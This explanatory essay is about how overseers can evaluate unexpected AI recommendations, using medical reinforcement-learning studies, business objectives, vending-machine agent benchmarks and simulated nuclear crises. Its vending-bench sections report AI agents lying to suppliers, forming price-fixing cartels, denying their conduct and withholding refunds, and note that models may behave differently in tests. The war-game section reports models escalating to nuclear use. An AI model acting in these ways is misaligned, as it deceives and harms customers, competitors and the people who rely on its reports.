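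A research plan can look original because it ignores a practical difficulty that an experienced researcher would have avoided. Reviewers may notice the difficulty only when they see weak results or a missing comparison.

The studies cover one field and small projects, and the ideas came from 2024 models, so newer systems may do better. The final scores were also reviewers' opinions, and an idea that needs years of work can be undervalued when it is tested in a short project. A poor result may also come from how the plan was carried out. Random assignment makes this less likely to favour one group overall, but it cannot show whether the idea or its execution was at fault in a single project.

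A research plan's appeal is some evidence of its quality, but it should count for less when a system can generate many plans and select the most attractive. Suppose the correlation between appeal and success is 0.3, and a plan's appeal is two standard deviations above average. If the relationship is linear, the plan's expected success is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average.

The same reasoning applies to a plan that looks bad. If reviewers reject every unappealing plan, they never learn how many would have worked. A laboratory could set aside part of its budget for small trials of a random sample of the rejected plans.

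### Cost, delay and judgement compared

| What is being checked | Cost of checking | Delay | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof with a Lean version | Computer time, plus expert time to read the formal statement | Often short once the formal proof exists | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether the result is new and important |
| A proof without a Lean version | Many hours of specialist work | Months or years for a major result | The same, and whether every step is valid |
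| A designed experiment | Equipment and skilled staff | Often months or longer | Whether the apparatus matches the design, and what the measurements mean |
| A research plan | A whole project, or a pilot | Often weeks or months | Whether the trial was fair, and whether the result was worth the effort |

A claim's difficulty doesn't determine how much effort it takes to check. Running a pilot for a research plan, for example, can take more effort than verifying a deep theorem by computer. An overseer should start with the check that takes the least effort and could show that the claim is wrong. For a theorem, this might be testing a special case of the formal statement or searching for earlier publications. For an experiment, it might be an independent calculation, and for a plan, a trial of the step most likely to fail.

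## Medical advice that contradicts practice

A reviewer who doubts a program's medical advice usually starts from records of past patients, because nobody can replay a patient's treatment the way a tester can replay a chess position. Doctors chose those patients' treatments for reasons that the records only partly contain, so a program can learn a pattern that is real but dangerous to act on.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

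In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned rules that people could read, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

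Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The doctors on the project also thought that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach care faster, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

Using the program's predictions to decide whom to admit could have killed people. The program estimated how likely patients were to die with the care they usually received, but a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how likely they are to die if sent home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die with their usual care. The program would correctly rank asthma patients as lower risk, and a hospital that sent them home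 for that reason would roughly quadruple their deaths.

Testing the program on more records would not have exposed the problem. The patients in those records would have received the same care, so a program that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their deaths better than a corrected one.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight, so they could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

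Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using data on 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can delete or redraw any part of this model, but has to notice the fault first. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a misleading pattern that matched doctors' expectations could easily have gone unnoticed.

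### What the AI Clinician recommended

Recommending a series of treatments is harder than predicting a death. Sepsis, an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure, often requires such a series. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to use.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices lead to the most reward. The researchers trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups. There were 25 possible treatments, combining five levels of fluid with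 five of vasopressor, and at each step the program could choose only from those that doctors had used reasonably often for that group. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second set of 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive care units, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the program recommended them 30% of the time. The estimated value of treatment on the reward scale was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the program.

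If *m* is the share of patients who die, the average reward is 100 − 200*m*, so these values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. This calculation ignores a small discount on later rewards, and including it would make the implied improvement even larger. New treatments for sepsis had repeatedly failed to reduce deaths over the previous 10 to 15 years, so a reduction of nearly two thirds from changing the doses of two familiar treatments is reason to look closely at how the researchers estimated it.

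### Estimating results from other people's decisions

Komorowski and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a decision rule would have done from records of decisions that someone else made. Their method, weighted importance sampling, relies mainly on patients whom doctors happened to treat as the rule advises. In its basic form, it has four steps:

1. Estimate how often doctors chose each treatment for each kind of patient.
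2. For every decision, take the treatment the patient received. Divide the probability that the rule would choose it by the probability that doctors would.
3. Multiply these ratios over all the patient's decisions to get the patient's weight.
4. Average the patients' outcomes using these weights.

In symbols, if patient *i* was in condition *s* and received treatment *a* at each step *t*, the weight is

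*w*ᵢ = Π P(*a* | *s*, rule) / P(*a* | *s*, doctors),

where the product runs over the steps. If *G*ᵢ is the patient's outcome, the estimated value of the rule is

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Suppose the rule always recommends the same treatment, and doctors choose that treatment with probability 0.6 at each of ten decisions. The chance that a patient receives it all ten times is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Only about six of every 1,000 patients would count toward the estimate. The other 994 would have a weight of zero because their doctors departed from the rule at least once. If one of the six died, the estimated death rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 64%.

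The number of usable patients falls quickly as decisions accumulate. Eighteen decisions correspond to 72 hours in four-hour steps.

| Chance that doctors match the rule at each decision | Patients per 1,000 who match throughout ten decisions | Patients per 1,000 who match throughout 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 349 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 599 | 397 |

Even the patients who count may count very unequally. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would give about as much information:

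ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ².

If six patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is six. If one patient has a weight of 90 and ten others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100² / 8,110, or about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what happened to one person.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem with a similar sepsis program. They defined effective sample size more simply, as the number of patients with a weight above zero, and it averaged only 25 of 3,855 test patients. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Under one evaluation method, a rule of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared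 to beat all the others, because the only patients whose treatment matched it had been well enough to go without them.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by assuming that the program would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose one of the other 24 treatments the rest of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. If doctors were equally likely to give the recommended treatment or a particular alternative, a patient who got the alternative once would have about 1/2,400 of the weight of an otherwise identical patient who always got the recommended treatment.

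A small effective sample can also make a rule look better than it is. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared many candidate rules on a scale where survival counts as 100 and death as 0. The rules with the smallest effective samples scored close to 100, which would mean almost no deaths, and scores fell as the effective sample grew. Sun and Tang chose one rule for its balance of score and effective sample size. It scored 94.9 on test patients (95% confidence interval 92.5 to 96.7), and the doctors' score of 94.1 lies well within that interval. The test set had roughly 2,750 patients, but the effective sample size was only 162.

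### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. Its developers restated and answered the objections in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

One objection was that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this result was misleading, since importance sampling keeps only the healthiest patients when it evaluates a no-drug rule. They argued that the same bias did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the program recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The higher doses show that the program did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but finding out whether the patients who matched its advice were as sick as the rest would require comparing the two groups.

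The critics also presented a patient with low blood pressure for whom they considered the recommended doses inappropriate. The developers replied that the recommendations came from the critics' own model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one selected patient proves little. That is a fair answer to this example. The developers also argued that their program stayed close to practice because, in 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. But if doctors match a recommendation only 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 will have received the recommended treatment at two decisions in a row.

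Another objection was that four hours is too long between decisions when blood pressure can change in minutes. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the steps were coarse and called them a compromise. Shorter steps give doctors more opportunities to depart from the rule, which leaves less usable data for evaluating it. In Sun and Tang's tests, rules with one-hour steps had effective sample sizes of about 48 under one training method, compared with 162 for four-hour steps. Rules with one- or two-hour steps still performed best overall under that method, but the pattern changed under another.

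As a second kind of evidence, the developers had reported in 2018 that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's advice. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own program, but also with rules that chose treatments at random or never treated anyone. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die. Most recommended doses are small by comparison, so the patients whose doses differ greatly from the recommendation are mainly the very sick. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician colleagues also co-wrote the Gottesman study.

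The developers wrote in their reply that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing. Its advice may still be right, since some specialists had independently suggested using less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier. But the records are not enough to determine whether the advice was sound.

### When to start vasopressin

A narrower recommendation is easier to evaluate. Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals,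 then tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

In the outside hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin much more often than doctors gave it.

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Program's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who receive it | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
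| Median norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score, from 0 to 24 | 9 | 7 |

The last three rows compare different groups of patients, because the doctors' figures cover only those who received vasopressin. The rule therefore does not necessarily start each patient's treatment an hour earlier. In one of the three outside datasets, its median starting time was later than the doctors', at five hours instead of four. The large change is in how many patients receive the drug.

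Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), and this was consistent across the outside datasets. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a death rate of about 35%, which is 12% fewer deaths, not 19%.

An unrecorded difference between patients could explain the result. Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, which would make the drug look harmful and the rule look worse than it is. But a team that starts vasopressin early may also be quicker to deal with the source of the infection, and the study had no data on that timing. By standard formulas, a hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it was associated with both the treatment decision and death by a risk ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1.8, depending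 on how one converts the odds ratio.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked for hidden differences using an outcome that treatment should not affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered block of time. An apparent effect would suggest a fault in the analysis. Finding no effect would be reassuring but could not rule out a bias that affects only the number of deaths.

Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a framework for doctors reading AI studies, cites a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) with vasopressin and similar drugs. It describes the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected and advises caution. These trials mostly tested whether the drug helps at all, and its timing may still matter. In VASST, a trial of 778 patients, vasopressin did not improve survival overall. But among patients with less severe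 shock, 35.8% of those on vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of the others, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. This is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup of a trial with no overall effect, but it points in the same direction as OVISS.

Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do (*Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*). The rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so much of any benefit might come simply from giving it early to nearly everyone.

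A randomised trial called VASSPR is testing such a policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate each month between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4. Enrolment began in February 2024, before OVISS appeared, and was due to close at the end of July 2025.

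The trial uses fixed thresholds, so even a clear benefit from the lower one would not show that OVISS's individual advice is better than a simple rule. Finding no significant difference would not refute OVISS either, because Peltan and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce 33% only to about 28.5%. The OVISS researchers plan to introduce their program in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

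### How the objective changes the verdict

The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival. Its critics wanted more attention to short-term goals such as blood pressure, but its developers cited trials in which improving such measurements had reduced survival. Whether a treatment that restores normal blood pressure counts as a success can therefore depend on the objective used to judge it.

OVISS used a mixed reward that combined death in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose. Frequent measurements help a program learn because it doesn't have to wait until a patient leaves hospital or dies. But the large trials found that vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine, and they did not find fewer deaths overall. A program could therefore earn part of its reward by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin, even if no more patients survived.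 This is why the study's separate analysis of deaths matters more than the rule's higher total reward.

The choice of objective also affects how to read earlier trials. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that in VANISH, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, and fewer patients given vasopressin needed dialysis. But the trial did not find fewer deaths overall.

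Quality of life can reverse a verdict based on survival. In this invented example, two rules each treat 100 patients.

| Objective | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients alive after a year | 70 | 68 |
| Of these, patients on dialysis | 20 | 8 |
| Patients alive without dialysis | 50 | 60 |
| Total if life on dialysis counts as 0.9 | 68 | 67.2 |
| Total if life on dialysis counts as 0.6 | 62 | 64.8 |

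Rule A saves more lives, but rule B is better for anyone who values a year on dialysis at less than about 0.83 of a year without it. More data on deaths would not settle the choice, and patients may reasonably choose differently.

Researchers can also define errors in a way that includes surprising but correct recommendations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of how doctors respond to AI advice, experts rated the possible treatments for each case, and the highest-rated one counted as optimal. This is a practical way to score decisions, but the best treatment would count as an error if experts wrongly rated it below another.

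### From records to a trial

An overseer should settle the objective first, then work through five checks, starting with those that put no patient at risk.

1. **Hidden causes.** Ask doctors why they treated some patients as the program advises and others differently, and see whether the records contain those reasons. The doctors on the pneumonia project explained the asthma pattern at a single meeting.

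2. **Overlap with practice.** Report the effective sample size and describe the patients who contribute most to it. If they are few or unusually healthy, the program should make a smaller change. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do, because records say little about treatments that nobody tried.

3. **Other hospitals.** Test the rule where doctors work differently. The asthma pattern would appear again in any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care, however far away it is. It should weaken or reverse in a hospital that treats them like everyone else.

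4. **Silent running.** Let the program make recommendations for current patients without showing them to the doctors in charge. This can reveal problems that old records hide. The AI Clinician, for example, used some laboratory results from the time when staff took the sample, before doctors could have seen them. Independent specialists can also review the largest disagreements. But because nobody follows the advice, silent running cannot show whether it would save lives.

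5. **A randomised trial.** Assign patients or hospitals at random to the program's advice or usual care. This balances the groups on average, even for causes that nobody recorded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 40% to 35%, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 1,500 in each group. If the true fall is only to 38%, it needs about 9,300. A third group treated by a simple fixed threshold would show whether the program's individual advice adds anything.

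## Business, public policy and war: when people disagree about the goal

Doctors may weigh survival against quality of life differently, but they all want the patient to do well. A company's owners and customers can want opposite things from the same plan, and the two sides in a war usually do. When an AI system proposes something strange in these fields, the overseer first has to find out what the objectors disagree about.

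### Facts, forecasts and values

Suppose a delivery company's AI system proposes ending evening deliveries to outlying villages and sending the vans to the city instead. Three managers call the plan a blunder, each for a different reason.

| Kind of disagreement | Objection | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The system's count of village orders is a year out of date." | The order records |
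| Forecast | "Village customers will stop ordering altogether." | A trial in randomly chosen villages, the results of similar cuts elsewhere and, eventually, what happens |
| Value | "Villages deserve the same service as the city." | None about the plan itself. Laws, contracts and surveys can show what the company owes people and what they want, but someone with authority has to choose. |

People often confuse disagreements about facts or forecasts with disagreements about values. A manager who finds the plan unfair may predict that it will lose money, because a forecast sounds more objective in a meeting. To tell which kind of disagreement it is, the overseer can ask each manager to assume that the system's figures and predictions are correct. If the objection disappears, it was about facts or forecasts, but if it remains, the manager disagrees about values. The overseer can also ask which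 trial result would change the manager's mind, since a trial won't end the dispute if no result would.

### Comparing plans under several objectives

Now suppose the managers agree on how well each of three plans would do, scored from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Profit | Fairness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan experts expected | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| The system's odd plan | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| A third plan | 5 | 3 | 4 |

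The third plan is worse than the other two on every objective, so choosing it is an error no matter how the managers weigh those objectives.

The choice between the other two depends on the weights. Let *p*, *f* and *s* be the weights on profit, fairness and speed. The odd plan scores higher if

9*p* + 4*f* + 6*s* > 6*p* + 7*f* + 5*s*,

which simplifies to 3*p* + *s* > 3*f*. In words, three times the weight on profit, plus the weight on speed, has to exceed three times the weight on fairness.

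| Weights on profit, fairness and speed | Expected plan | Odd plan | Third plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

A manager using the first set of weights will consider the odd plan clever, and one using the last will consider it a mistake, even though both understand the plan.

The same calculation shows when a forecast matters. With equal weights, the odd plan averages 6.3 and the expected plan 6.0. If the odd plan's profit score were 7 instead of 9, its average would fall to 5.7, below the expected plan's. The plans tie when that score is 8, so managers who weight the objectives equally only need to find out whether it will be above or below 8.

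A weighted sum also allows enough profit to make up for any amount of unfairness. Someone who requires a fairness score of at least 5 would reject the odd plan even if it scored 10 on profit. An objective such as "profit within the law" works this way, ruling out illegal plans before anyone compares profits.

### Plain blunders in a shop

Experiments with AI shopkeepers have produced both obvious mistakes and profitable conduct that many people would reject. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic later acknowledged that the store lost money over time and that employees had goaded the model into selling things, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

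Selling the cubes below cost was a genuine error, even though the employees who bought them may have been delighted. The agreed goal was profit, and the model could have charged more or refused the sale.

A business may accept a loss to attract customers, so a loss is not always an error. Mona, an AI agent that Andon Labs tested in physical retail, lost money on one event in return for exposure, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a news digest. Whether that was a mistake depends on how many customers the event was expected to attract. If it lost 3,000 kronor and each new regular customer brings in 150 kronor of profit, for example, it has to attract 20 of them to break even. An overseer should ask for the expected number before the event, because almost any loss can be described as an investment afterwards.

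Some AI decisions are errors under any reasonable weighting of profit, fairness and speed. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which introduced a simulated vending business as a test for AI agents, includes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine. The model searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed an imaginary executive team about a critical failure and gave notice that the business was closing. It could not close the business, and it then sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees.

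When an agent's poor performance is less obvious, its results can be compared with those of a simple rule. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language model agents tested did worse than a rule-based method of stock control. An expert who watched one of those four send a van to a half-full machine might have wondered whether it had foreseen a rush. The agent's overall result makes that explanation less likely, though it can't show which visits were mistakes.

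Better models have since taken on larger businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

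### Profits that many people would reject

As the models stopped making simple mistakes, their methods became the main concern. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with difficult suppliers and other disruptions. Each model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

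Claude Opus 4.6 set a Vending-Bench record in February 2026 with an average final balance of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for Gemini 3, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It counted unpaid refunds as savings and falsely claimed to be loyal to a supplier. Futurism reported that in the Arena it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

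Claude Opus 5 raised the single-player record to $11,181.87 in July. TechFeed reports that it came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Claude made up better offers from rival suppliers when negotiating. Without being told to, it also became a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against it. The model later proposed similar arrangements anyway, in which competitors would divide up the products or set minimum prices. Across six Arena runs, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds.

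These methods look different under different objectives.

| Conduct | Highest final balance | Profit within the law | Profit through honest dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling cubes below cost for no later gain | Error | Error | Error |
| Inventing a rival supplier's quote | Sound if it gets a lower price | Depends on the law that applies | Ruled out |
| Ignoring complaints that deserve a refund | Sound if customers keep buying | Ruled out where the law requires a refund | Ruled out |
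| Fixing prices with competitors | Sound if the cartel holds | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The best defence of the models is that they did what the test rewarded. Andon Labs scored them on their money balance, and the customers were simulated, so nobody suffered when a refund wasn't paid. Poker players also deceive each other, and nobody calls a bluff dishonest. On this view the high balance is a success, and the designers should have included the law in the score if they wanted a lawful business. The models' behaviour is close to specification gaming, except that the designers knew the test might reward ruthless conduct.

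Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs questions the assumption that a model will behave better outside a simulation. According to TechFeed, he argues that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. A few days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because a model may be honest in ordinary audits and deceptive when profit is its only stated goal. A company considering using the model to manage a shop should therefore test it with the instructions the shop will use.

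A cartel also shows why total profit is a poor measure of whether a business does any good. Suppose water costs $1 a bottle to supply, and two sellers together sell 100 bottles a day at $2, for a profit of $100. They agree to charge $3 and sell 70 bottles, so their profit rises to $140. The 70 remaining buyers pay $70 more in total, and the 30 who stop buying lose about $15 in benefit if demand falls steadily as the price rises. Customers therefore lose about $85, which is more than twice the sellers' $40 gain.

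The number of agreements a model breaks does not settle how badly it behaved either. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement without telling Kimi K3 for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. This was disloyal to Kimi K3, but customers are usually better off when a price truce collapses. A reviewer who cares about honesty and one who cares about low prices could disagree about whether Opus 5 should keep its next truce.

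### Whether the misconduct pays

The claim that dishonest conduct raises profit is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, showed none of their deception, and performed worse. Some of the old behaviour then returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it lying to a supplier about a lower quote and planning to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

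But GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception, according to Distill Intelligence, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead of Opus 5 while breaking far fewer truces. These models differ in many other ways, so none of the comparisons can isolate the effect of dishonesty.

Andon Labs could run a better test by giving Opus 5 the same suppliers and customers twice, once with its usual instructions and once with an added instruction to obey the law and tell the truth. If the balance stayed about the same, the lies would have gained nothing, and profit and honesty would not be in conflict. If the added instruction lowered the balance by $2,000, that would be the cost of honesty in this simulation, and the owners would still have to decide whether to accept that loss.

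Adding fines would make the simulation more realistic but would not settle the question of values. Suppose joining a cartel earns a business $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so a system that maximises expected profit would still join. An owner who wants a lawful business has to explicitly forbid the system from joining.

### A rule for sharing money

Governments often have to choose between plans that benefit different people, and voting is the usual way to decide. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) used votes as the objective for an AI system.

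People played an online investment game in which they could keep their money or put some of it into a shared fund that benefited everyone. They started with unequal amounts. An AI system had to learn a rule for paying out the fund that most players would vote for. The players then tried its rule and one designed by people, and a majority voted for the system's rule. That rule partly corrected the differences in starting wealth and gave less to free riders, people who benefit from the fund without contributing much.

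A rule that does both can look odd, as an example with two players shows. One player starts with ten coins and contributes five, while the other starts with two and contributes both. The fund doubles the seven coins to 14.

| Rule for paying out the fund | Richer player receives | Poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 7 | 7 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 10 | 4 |
| In proportion to the share of starting wealth contributed | 4.7 | 9.3 |

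Under the last rule, the player who put in more coins gets fewer back. An accountant might take this for a mistake in the formula, but someone who thinks people should be rewarded for their sacrifice would consider it fair. The numbers are invented, and the rule is a simple example of how a payment can reflect both starting wealth and contribution.

The system's rule was sound as a way to win votes. The result also shows that a system can find a popular rule without its designers first defining fairness. But a popular rule may not be a good one, because a majority can vote for its own benefit at everyone else's expense. Suppose one rule pays five people 12, 12, 12, 2 and 2 coins, and another pays each person nine. Three of the five do better under the first rule, so it wins the vote. But the second rule pays out 45 coins instead of 40 and leaves nobody with only two.

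A majority vote may not even identify a best rule. In the next example, three people divide 12 coins.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If everyone votes for the rule that pays them more, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. A system trained to win votes could justify any of the three rules, depending on which alternative that rule was put up against. A rule that beats one alternative would not necessarily beat all the others.

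There is still good reason to use votes, because voters have to live with the rule, and someone also has to choose any other objective, such as the total payout or the payout to the poorest player. Voters in the experiment had also tried both rules, which citizens can seldom do with two tax systems before an election. But people who vote on how to divide small sums in an online game may vote differently when their pensions are at stake, and a government would also have to decide who gets a vote and which choices to rule out even if a majority wants them.

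### Simulated nuclear crises

War raises the same problem with far more at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers the game used to rank them. Both sides acted at the same time, and the one that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side with a large enough lead won outright.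 Twelve of the games also had a deadline, when the side with more territory won.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target rather than the enemy's cities. The win-loss records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline |
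|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the game pushed a less extreme nuclear action to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

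GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. It also went from winning none of four games without a deadline to winning six of eight with one, but this improvement is less certain. If its six wins had been randomly distributed among the 12 games, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

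### Error, sound play or a product of the rules

One can argue that the escalation was an error because a real government wants above all for its people to survive. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and signals, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. Each action also carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that would escalate it further. At 10%, a leader who takes ten of these actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. A government that cared about survival could have accepted a small loss of territory instead, and the models always had that option.

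The models also misjudged each other. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory at turn 11 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve, although a player that far ahead has good reason to consider what a desperate opponent might do. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

By the rules of the simulation, though, much of the escalation was sound. If *a* is one side's level of escalation, *b* is the other's and *k* is a positive constant, the basic rule is roughly

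territory gained = *k*(*a* − *b*).

Whatever the other side does, a higher *a* gains more territory that turn. This decided one game over mineral deposits, in which GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. The side with more territory would get everything, so restraint meant certain defeat. GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. A player who will otherwise lose everything has nothing to lose by gambling, just as a Diplomacy program may take large risks when its scoring rule rewards them.

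The actual game was more complicated than the formula, since fighting also destroyed both sides' forces. But how bad nuclear war is for the people living through it did not affect who won. Suppose a leader who holds back will certainly lose, while a nuclear strike brings a 60% chance of victory, a 30% chance of ordinary defeat and a 10% chance of all-out war. If victory counts as 1 and both defeat and all-out war count as 0, the strike is worth 0.6 and restraint is worth 0. If all-out war counts as −20 instead, the strike is worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, and restraint is better. Restraint is the better choice whenever all-out war counts as worse than −6.

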